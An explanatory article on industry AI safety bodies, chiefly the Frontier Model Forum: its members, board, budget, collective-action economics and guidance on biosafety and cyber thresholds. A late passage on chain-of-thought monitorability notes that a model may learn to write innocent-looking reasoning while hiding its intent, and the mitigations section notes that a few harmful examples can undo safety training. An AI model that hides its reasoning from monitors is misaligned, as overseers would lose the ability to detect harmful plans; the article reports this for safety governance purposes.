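# Industry and Multistakeholder Bodies for AI Safety: The Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and Similar Consortia

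## Why competing AI developers form joint safety bodies

Industry and multistakeholder bodies for AI safety are organisations through which competing AI developers work together to make their systems less dangerous. Some admit only companies, while others include universities, charities and civil society groups, and a few exist because a government asked for them. Between them, they write shared guidance, pass warnings between developers, pay for research and build common tests. The Partnership on AI dates from 2016 and the Frontier Model Forum from 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on another body, which would set standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

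Much of this work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Because that level changes as the technology advances, rules for frontier models need a way to define them. Lawmakers have used the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The Frontier Model Forum uses performance instead. Its *Our mission* page counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, a deliberately loose test that includes more companies than the current leader.

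### Four kinds of body

The bodies differ in who convenes them, who pays and who decides. An industry association's members are companies in one trade, which fund and govern it. The Frontier Model Forum is the main example in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in 2023 (Campus Technology, *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*, 2023). Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. It has the usual US tax status for trade associations, 501(c)(6), but it says it does no lobbying.

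In a multistakeholder body, companies share membership and governance with universities, civil society or others. The Partnership on AI is a charity whose bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Foundations and corporate donors fund it, and the board must approve every new partner. The organisation distinguishes itself from the first kind of body, stating on its *About Us* page, "We are not a trade group or advocacy organization."

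In a government-convened consortium, a public agency brings outside organisations together. NIST, the US standards agency, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including developers, universities, non-profits and local governments. Members had to sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reports that they also paid $1,000 a year. NIST makes the decisions, and in May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the change.

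A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually with powers that a government delegates and supervises. AI has none yet, so the standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) describes how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. Its staff examine members, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has final authority over FINRA's rules, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. People from outside the industry hold most of FINRA's board seats (FINRA, *Serving Investors and Members*, 2024).

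Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on FINRA in July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). The plan that followed, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), leaves out the government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This makes SAFA hard to classify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said what it could do to a developer that breaks its rules, so for now it looks more like an industry association that writes standards than like FINRA.

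### The collective action problem

The usual explanation for why rivals cooperate on safety comes from economics. They face a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. Safety work takes money and time. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins the largest reward, a company that cuts its testing gains an advantage over its rivals, which then have a reason to cut theirs.

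Suppose companies A and B build similar models, and each can add a safeguard to its own model at a cost of 4. Each safeguard averts an accident that would wreck public confidence in the whole industry, so it is worth 3 to each company, whichever one installs it. If A acts alone, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, so it leaves the safeguard out, and B does the same for the same reason. Yet each safeguard would bring the two companies a combined 6, which is 2 more than it costs. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

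| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

When both adopt, each pays 4 and benefits from two averted accidents, for a net gain of 2. When only A adopts, A loses 1 and B gains 3 without paying anything. This is the free-rider problem, and trust between the companies does not solve it. Under Askell and colleagues' rule, A cooperates if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability *p* that B will cooperate too. Adopting gives A 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and not adopting gives it 3*p*. Not adopting is therefore better by 1 at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will adopt. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation. The other four all change the payoffs in the table: more to gain when everyone cooperates, less to lose from being the only one, less to gain from exploiting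 the others, and more to lose when nobody cooperates.

The case for joint safety bodies depends largely on the assumption that one company's accident hurts its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a single careless developer could devastate the entire industry, much as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island damaged every reactor operator's public standing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that developers cannot credibly commit to cooperate even when they want to.

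Companies' behavior offers some evidence of this. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas also reports that OpenAI shortened its testing before release. Anthropic is not neutral when it blames its rivals for its own broken promise, but its explanation is what one would expect from the table.

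Anthropic's guarantee was a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to keep. Developers collect many such promises in a frontier AI framework. In this published policy, a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and states what it will do if a model has one.

Askell and colleagues concede that the theory has limits. It assumes that the first company to market gains at least a moderate advantage, but in many industries late entrants do better. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which the three do not believe. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make an unsafe product expensive for its maker. In the example, if A's liability for an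 accident were high enough to make its own safeguard worth 5 to it, A would spend the 4 without any joint body. Joint bodies are therefore most needed where the law and the market give companies the least reason to invest in safety.

### What changes the result

Cost-sharing is the simplest remedy. If A and B split the cost of each safeguard, each pays 2, gains 3 and comes out 1 ahead. Neither can shirk, because the deal ends if either refuses. Cost-sharing is harder in larger groups. Suppose six companies would each gain 3 from a single safeguard that costs 4. Any two of them could split the cost and profit, so the other four can wait for someone else to pay.

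Companies can also lower the cost of a safeguard for each other. If B shares a technique that cuts A's cost from 4 to 2.5, A will install the safeguard out of self-interest, so no one has to enforce an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation that work this way, including exchanging safety methods, reporting incidents to one another and pooling computing power. This may be why information exchange is one of the easier things for rivals to agree on. Frontier Model Forum members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.

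Monitoring works differently because it helps only when companies meet repeatedly, as they do at each new release. Suppose A and B have both adopted the safeguard, so that each earns 2 a round. If A quietly drops its safeguard, it earns 3 in that round, but once B finds out and drops its own, both earn 0 from then on. A gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, which leaves it worse off as long as the chance of a further round is better than one in three. This deterrent depends on B being able to find out. Askell and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is keeping to an agreement, and that vague agreements don't make clear what to enforce. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, since a company about to pull far ahead has little to fear from later retaliation.

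A penalty works even in a single round. If the club imposes a fine of 2 on any member without the safeguard, a company that skips it while the other adopts gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from adopting. If both skip it, each gets −2, which is worse than the −1 from adopting alone. Any fine above 1 would be enough if it were certain, but if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be above 4.

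A club with no penalties leaves the original table unchanged. Its members can sign the guidance, benefit from whatever safety the others provide and save the 4. Fines alone are not enough if membership is optional, because a company can resign, or never join, and collect its 3 from outside. Thomas therefore emphasizes compulsory membership, since no developer loses ground by spending on safety if every developer must meet the same standard. He wrote that in April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the new standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Askell and colleagues similarly link successful self-regulation in other industries to a government regulator that can impose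 sanctions.

Even a safety body that enforced its rules perfectly would adopt only safeguards that were worth the cost to its members. Suppose a safeguard costs 7 and is worth 3 to each of the body's two member companies and 20 to everybody else. The companies would leave it out, even without free riding, because their combined benefit of 6 is less than the cost. Only outside pressure, such as a law or the threat of a lawsuit, would make them adopt it.

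### Less public-spirited motives

This reasoning doesn't depend on companies caring about the public, and it gives them other reasons to join, such as reputation. If the industry's good name is a shared asset, its members will want to protect it, and looking careful is easier than being careful. A company that joins a safety body without changing its conduct gets reputational cover. If joining raises its standing by 1, it gains that 1 and keeps its 4. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李 reports a similar suspicion about new institutions in general from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to respond to public worry. This is a single anonymous opinion, though from someone who had seen such a body from the inside.

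Developers also form joint bodies to influence future rules. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation, as Askell and colleagues note, and legislators can use an existing standard as a draft. In its founding statement, the Frontier Model Forum offered to "feed into" the work of the G7, the OECD and a US-EU council. The motive for such an offer is hard to infer. Developers know things about their models that officials do not, so a company would have reason to propose a draft whether it wanted good rules or weak ones. SAFA's origins do not settle the matter either. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that the three companies first wanted federal oversight and fell back on a private body when a draft White House order stalled, which would be unexpected if they were trying to keep the government out.

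Joint standards can also shut out newcomers if established companies write rules that only they can meet. 李 reports this fear about SAFA, especially on behalf of developers who release their models openly. Thomas thinks the danger is small, because anyone who can spend billions of dollars training a frontier model can also afford to comply. This answers the worry about cost but does less for open developers. They may struggle with what a rule requires, since a company can suspend a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

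Inspections and fines that hold companies to a safeguard could also enforce a cartel's prices. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is a collective action problem for companies, but customers benefit when companies fail to solve it. Competition law exists partly to prevent companies from solving it, and Felstead argues that fear of that law may also deter developers from making useful safety agreements.

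### Timeline

- September 2016: Large technology companies announce the Partnership on AI.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- Later in 2023: The Forum's founding companies and philanthropic donors start the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research.
- 8 February 2024: NIST launches AISIC.
- March 2025: The Forum's members sign their information-sharing agreement.
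- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 29 May 2026: NIST announces AISIC's new name, the NIST AI Consortium.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.
- 24 September 2026: The Information reports the plan for SAFA, with a launch hoped for by early 2027.
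- 10 November 2026: Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports the Forum's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

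## The Frontier Model Forum's members, board and budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Earlier that month, the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, had agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. The founders' joint statement (Anthropic, 2023) lists four objectives for the Forum: advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

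The founders also made promises that outsiders can check. They said they would write a charter, set up an executive board and appoint an advisory board. They would also consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design, build a public library of technical evaluations, and open a secure channel for companies and governments to exchange information about risks.

### What became of the promises

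The Forum was quick to hire an executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023, form a board of company representatives and admit its first new members in May 2024. It has also published guidance steadily, and its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. The information channel took 20 months to set up. The agreement behind it is between the member companies, although the founders had promised a mechanism that would also include governments.

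The consultation is harder to judge. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), Meserole reported meetings with leading figures from civil society and academia, but the Forum has not published what they asked for or whether it changed anything as a result.

The public library of tests never appeared. The closest substitute is a handful of tests that the AI Safety Fund paid for, including a set of 322 questions on laboratory virology that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use. Not publishing such tests is defensible, because a detailed test of dangerous knowledge can itself be dangerous. The Forum also quietly dropped its fourth objective, so its current list of aims no longer mentions climate change or cancer. It now concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

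As far as the public record shows, the founders did not keep their promise of an advisory board. They had planned to fill it within months with people from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In December 2023 Meserole wrote that the Forum would announce the board in 2024. An early version of the Forum's *Our mission* page described a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, but the Forum has since removed that sentence, and its list of news includes no announcement of one. The missing board matters more than the missing library because it was the only part of the design that gave outsiders a standing role. Its members could have objected in public if the companies ignored their advice.

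### How a company gets in

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must first show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The requirement was stricter at launch, when a member had to do both, with models more capable than the most advanced existing models. Under the current definition, a developer some months behind the leader can still qualify.

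The second criterion is a track record of safety. The company must have publicly acknowledged that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and published its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews can delay or suspend a deployment. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

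Last, the company commits to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to paying for its safety work for at least three years.

The rule about delays comes closest to governing what a developer does, but it only requires a company to have a process that "may lead to" a delay, not to have delayed anything. Outsiders can read the published guidelines, but they can't see the evidence that an applicant gives the Forum about its internal reviews. The Forum also doesn't explain on its membership page who decides on an application, or whether it checks again after a company has joined.

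Amazon and Meta went through this process in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum announced that both had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and had a record of building safety measures into development. The word "toward" suggests that a company could join before it had a frontier model. The announcement did not describe what either company had submitted.

### Who belongs and who does not

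*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's membership page lists the same six, and its news list shows no new members after May 2024. In November 2026, all of them except Meta gave statements for the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but Meta's absence from a press release is very weak evidence that it has left.

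All six companies are based in the United States. Elon Musk's xAI is the most prominent American developer outside the Forum. The Forum has given no public reason for xAI's absence, so it is unclear whether xAI applied, failed to qualify or never wanted to join. Inflection signed the White House commitments in 2023 but did not join either.

No Chinese laboratory belongs to the Forum, although the published membership criteria contain no rule about nationality. The obstacle may be that the Forum treats some Chinese developers as a source of risk. Meserole devoted one section of his testimony to adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. He warned that foreign rivals could use it to speed up their progress, and he noted accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled American models this way. The Forum would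 have trouble admitting such rivals while its members exchange warnings about them. Their absence limits what the Forum can do about the collective action problem, because a member that spends more on safety still competes with companies that have made no commitments to the Forum.

### Tax status and lobbying

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* page, which covers another 501(c)(6) body, describes the category as business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar groups that aim to improve business conditions. Donors cannot deduct gifts to such a body the way they can deduct gifts to a charity, but it can lobby for its members' common interests with far fewer limits than a charity faces. The Forum therefore chose its policy against lobbying and could reverse it.

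There is some evidence that the Forum has kept to it. In its tax return for its first year, from July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum declared that it had spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, which is consistent with spending nothing. The return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes US tax data.

Whether the Forum lobbies depends on what counts as lobbying. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023), published on the day of the launch, quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan regards any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking as potential lobbying. By that standard the Forum does lobby. It sent five written comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but then recommended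 that policymakers strengthen existing information channels, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

US disclosure law does not treat testimony to Congress or comments in a public proceeding as lobbying, so the Forum's claim is accurate in the legal sense. The claim applies only to the Forum itself, and its six members can still lobby on their own behalf.

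Fagan thought policymakers, rather than the companies, were responsible for resisting undue influence. He also thought regulators would always know less than developers about how the systems work, which makes that responsibility hard to meet.

### The board

Each member company appoints one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists the following six.

| Company | Director | Job title |
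|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

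Four of the six have job titles in policy or external affairs, and none of the six titles suggests that its holder runs safety tests or decides when a model is ready for release. On its first tax return, the Forum reported that each company director spent one hour a week on the role.

The companies seem to regard the Forum largely as part of their dealings with governments and the public. The directors oversee the Forum's technical work but other people do it, so this doesn't mean the work is poor. The Forum's biology group, for instance, meets regularly with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. The directors' titles are also an unreliable guide to their influence. A head of policy may help decide whether a model is safe to release, or may only hear about the decision afterwards.

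The lack of outside directors is a clearer limitation. Every board member works for a company that the Forum might one day need to criticize. The Forum's first tax return lists four of the five voting board members as independent, although all four worked for the companies that funded it. The tax authority's test of independence mainly concerns whether a director has a financial relationship with the organisation itself. FINRA and the Partnership on AI, by contrast, both have directors from outside the industry.

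### Money and staff

The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in FY2024 and $3 million in FY2025. Programs accounted for 55% of its spending in FY2024, administration for 42% and development for 3%. In FY2025, the shares were 61%, 35% and 4%.

According to its tax return, the Forum took in $2,000,000 in dues in its first year and spent $1,026,420, about half. The return labels the year FY2023, but it is probably the same year as FY2024 in the annual report. Pay and benefits cost $401,888, legal fees $202,278 and advertising $165,105. Meserole was the only employee until March 2024, which helps to explain both the unspent money and the large share spent on administration. The Forum did not have its accounts audited that year and had no whistleblower policy.

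The Forum's membership page does not list its fee, but $500,000 per company would fit the figures. At that rate, four founders would pay a total of $2 million, and six members would pay $3 million. The accounts for June 2024 also show that the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000, which looks like one late payment.

In his testimony, Meserole also credited the Forum with allocating more than $10 million for research. That money belongs to the AI Safety Fund, which has its own donors, and the Forum's first tax return shows no grants.

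An organisation with $3 million a year can employ perhaps a dozen people, if each costs $250,000 including overheads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Operations Manager* advertisement is for one person to help with finance, personnel matters, contractors and events, which gives a sense of its scale. Compared with $3 million, the 2024 revenue of the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for technology companies, was about five times as large, at $15.5 million, and FINRA's budget is more than 400 times as large.

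A staff of that size can bring experts together, write and edit guidance, and run a secure channel for warnings. It could not independently test the models of six of the world's largest AI developers, or inspect their laboratories, unless the companies lent it people and computing power. The companies already lend it people for its working groups, so more work goes into the Forum's publications than its budget reflects. Relying on its members for experts also leaves the Forum badly placed to audit them.

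A careless developer that spends billions of dollars on training could afford the likely $500,000 fee as easily as a careful one, and would get reputational cover in return. Membership is therefore evidence that a company is careful only to the extent that it has to behave well to join and stay in.

### No published power to punish

The Forum has published no rule that lets it fine, suspend or expel a member, and it has never announced any action against one. Its membership criteria deal with entry. Its bylaws may contain an expulsion clause, as those of many associations do.

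Such a rule would have been of little use in two recent cases. By April 2026 Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, and OpenAI had reportedly shortened its testing before release. Both were still members in June. Neither change clearly broke the admission criteria. The criteria call for a review that can delay a release, but they set no minimum length for testing and do not forbid a company from weakening its own promises.

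Expulsion would still have some force if the Forum were willing to use it. The expelled company would be publicly embarrassed and would presumably lose access to the other members' warnings about threats. But the other members would lose that company's warnings too, and the Forum would lose about a sixth of its income if members pay equal fees. Each director voting on the expulsion would also represent a company that could later be expelled.

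The Information reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun planning a new body to set standards instead of using the Forum. One possible reason is that Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, and its chief executive reportedly argued against the plan.

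## How the Frontier Model Forum turns company practice into shared guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's small staff relies on specialists at the member companies to produce guidance. The Forum's four workstreams cover AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. The biology workstream's experts met bi-monthly to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards, according to the Forum's *Annual Report*.

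The Forum publishes the results in short issue briefs and longer technical reports. An issue brief covers one topic, such as what red teaming means or how to measure training compute. A technical report explains how developers carry out part of a frontier AI framework.

### From a list of tests to a biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety work shows the full process of turning company practice into shared guidance. By late 2024, developers and academics were running many different tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they had few shared terms for them. In December 2024 the Forum published a taxonomy that sorted the tests by method. In a benchmark, a model answers fixed questions or performs fixed tasks. In a red-team exercise, experts try to get harmful help from the model. In a controlled study, some people attempt a task with the model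 and others with ordinary resources such as internet search.

The taxonomy also sorted tests by whether they measure general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to carry out research automatically. An appendix lists 18 public documents about such tests, half of them from four member companies. At this stage the Forum was mapping existing work and did not recommend running any particular test.

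The next problem was how much to publish. Readers need details to judge a test, but the same details can help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, divides the information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations.
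- **Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers:** full threat scenarios and detailed methods.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, which stay with those who need to act on them until the developer fixes the problem or a set period passes, perhaps 12 months.

Outsiders can check a developer's published report against parts of this list. For example, the Forum recommends that developers publish their full results on public benchmarks and say how well humans did on the same task. But the exceptions are broad enough that a developer can withhold key findings, or even the name of the model it tested, if the results look hazardous.

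The Frontier Model Forum published the threshold in May 2025, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". The developer should then consider further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum found that the six members' own frameworks already contained slight variations of this idea. The table shows how the members' versions differed at the time. Microsoft's baseline comes from a Forum report published a month later.

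| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person without expertise in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools |
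| Microsoft | A low-skilled person, or a medium-skilled one at the tier below | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The baseline in the last column can change the result. Suppose 5% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 15% with the tools available today, and 20% with a new model. The model adds 15 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but 5 over Amazon's. If both companies treated 10 points as significant, the model would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

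The Frontier Model Forum does not set a numerical threshold for "significant." It acknowledges that the term is ambiguous and that each developer has to use its own judgment, which makes results hard to compare between companies. It names five abilities that would be strong warning signs, including helping someone acquire materials and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But it advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, so a model cannot fail because of one test. The companies therefore share a concern but have not agreed on what level of risk is unacceptable.

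### The Seoul commitments and what the frameworks share

The members' frameworks resemble one another partly because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were made outside the Forum. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company promised to publish a frontier AI framework. The commitments are voluntary, but California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

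The Frontier Model Forum's work on cyber risks summarises the common elements that frameworks take from the commitments. A developer identifies the main dangers, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. The developer also states who oversees these decisions.

Here too, company practice came before the commitments made in Seoul. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions that year. The Seoul commitments spread the idea to companies that had not yet adopted it. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

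METR checked the 12 policies for nine elements. Half of the policies belong to Forum members, so the results can also be used to compare members with other developers.

| Element of the policy | Forum members (of 6) | Other developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Security against theft of the model | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
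| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
| Process for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |

Five of the six members have policies with all nine elements, and Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development. Members and non-members differ most on drawing out a model's full abilities, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The only non-member whose policy includes that element is G42, an Emirati company, and its policy has the other eight as well.

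The Forum may have helped its members write fuller policies, but these counts cannot show that. Companies had to publish safety guidelines to join, so the Forum selected developers that had already done some of this work. METR also recorded only whether a policy contained each element, not how strong the element was or whether the company followed it. METR used the December 2025 versions of the policies, so the table may not reflect Anthropic's removal of a safety guarantee by April 2026.

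The members differ more in which dangers they cover. All six include biological weapons and cyberattacks. All but Meta also cover AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind covers the most, adding harmful manipulation and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend).

### What the technical reports ask of a developer

The Forum's first technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), describes three ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. The quickest is to compare it with an older model. If the new one consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release, the developer may not need to test further. A bottleneck assessment checks the model for a particular skill that would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The most realistic method is a threat simulation, in which novices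 attempt a safe imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

The Frontier Model Forum gives practical advice on each method. It recommends that developers test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since attackers may find a way around the refusals. It also recommends leaving a safety margin, because users often discover better techniques after a release. Much else is optional, and each of the five sections on implementation includes a sentence letting developers adapt the approach to their circumstances.

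The report comes closest to setting a threshold when it suggests that the bottleneck probably remains if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on key tasks. It does not quantify "well below", and the Forum concedes that the report does not give detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to need more safeguards.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The report describes a decision in two steps. The developer first asks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released. The report gives a rough figure of tens of billions of dollars in damage, but only to indicate which risks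 belong in a framework.

The report is more useful on a disagreement about baselines. A company can measure risk against a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2023, or against whatever is available when it releases a model. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict. A moving baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company restricts any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points or more over existing tools. Ten successive models that each add 4 points would all pass, though together they would raise the chance by 40 points.

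Some members' policies reflected the collective action problem, since their safeguards could depend on what other developers did. In June 2025, OpenAI's framework let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. The adjustment could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI had to remain more protective than the rival. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current level across the field and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop one company from undercutting the rest, but the minimum standard would drop if all the companies relaxed theirs together.

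Later that month the Frontier Model Forum published a report on safeguards, which it calls mitigations and groups into five types. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse, restrict who can use it, or help governments and others defend themselves. The Forum acknowledges that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and that removing dangerous biology from the training data also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. It observes that developers typically combine several safeguards, and leaves the choice of combination to them. In the report's summary, the Forum calls for testing whether the safeguards work but gives no success rate they must reach.

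The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers testing by outsiders, who can check a developer's own tests, run different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum wants them to be independent and technically rigorous, and to protect the secrets they see. It lets the company decide whether and when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. For open-ended tests, the Forum also accepts employees as assessors if they are sufficiently independent of the teams they assess. It describes the paper's contents as current practice "rather than prescribed standards", and adds that such standards do not yet exist.

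The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies the whole approach to cyber risk. It identifies two common thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and the second if it carries out an entire attack without human help. The members again word the thresholds differently. Amazon's version concerns a moderately skilled attacker who finds and exploits valuable new vulnerabilities. Meta's includes large-scale fraud as well as automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network.

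Common thresholds would mean more if the companies used the same tests, but the Frontier Model Forum found little overlap. Of the nine cyber benchmarks it lists, seven are each cited by only one of its six members, and the other two are each cited by three. Even companies that use the same test may give the model different tools, which makes their scores hard to compare. The Forum also repeats a sentence from its biosafety brief of nine months earlier, saying that it may be useful to establish consensus on what counts as "significant" help.

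### Newer subjects

The Forum's early briefs covered basics, beginning with a definition of red teaming in October 2023. By 2026 it had moved on to problems that come with more capable models. In January of that year it published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, according to its list of publications. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitorability is how well a developer can spot harmful plans by reading that reasoning.

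The Frontier Model Forum had discussed the idea briefly in its mitigations report. The Forum warned that a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while hiding what it intends, and suggested avoiding training methods that could encourage this. Most of the earlier guidance covered how to test and protect a model, but this advice affects how a company builds one.

In June 2026, the Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Three months earlier, it had answered a request for information on the same subject from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. Other briefs that year covered tests in multiple languages, information sharing and adversarial distillation.

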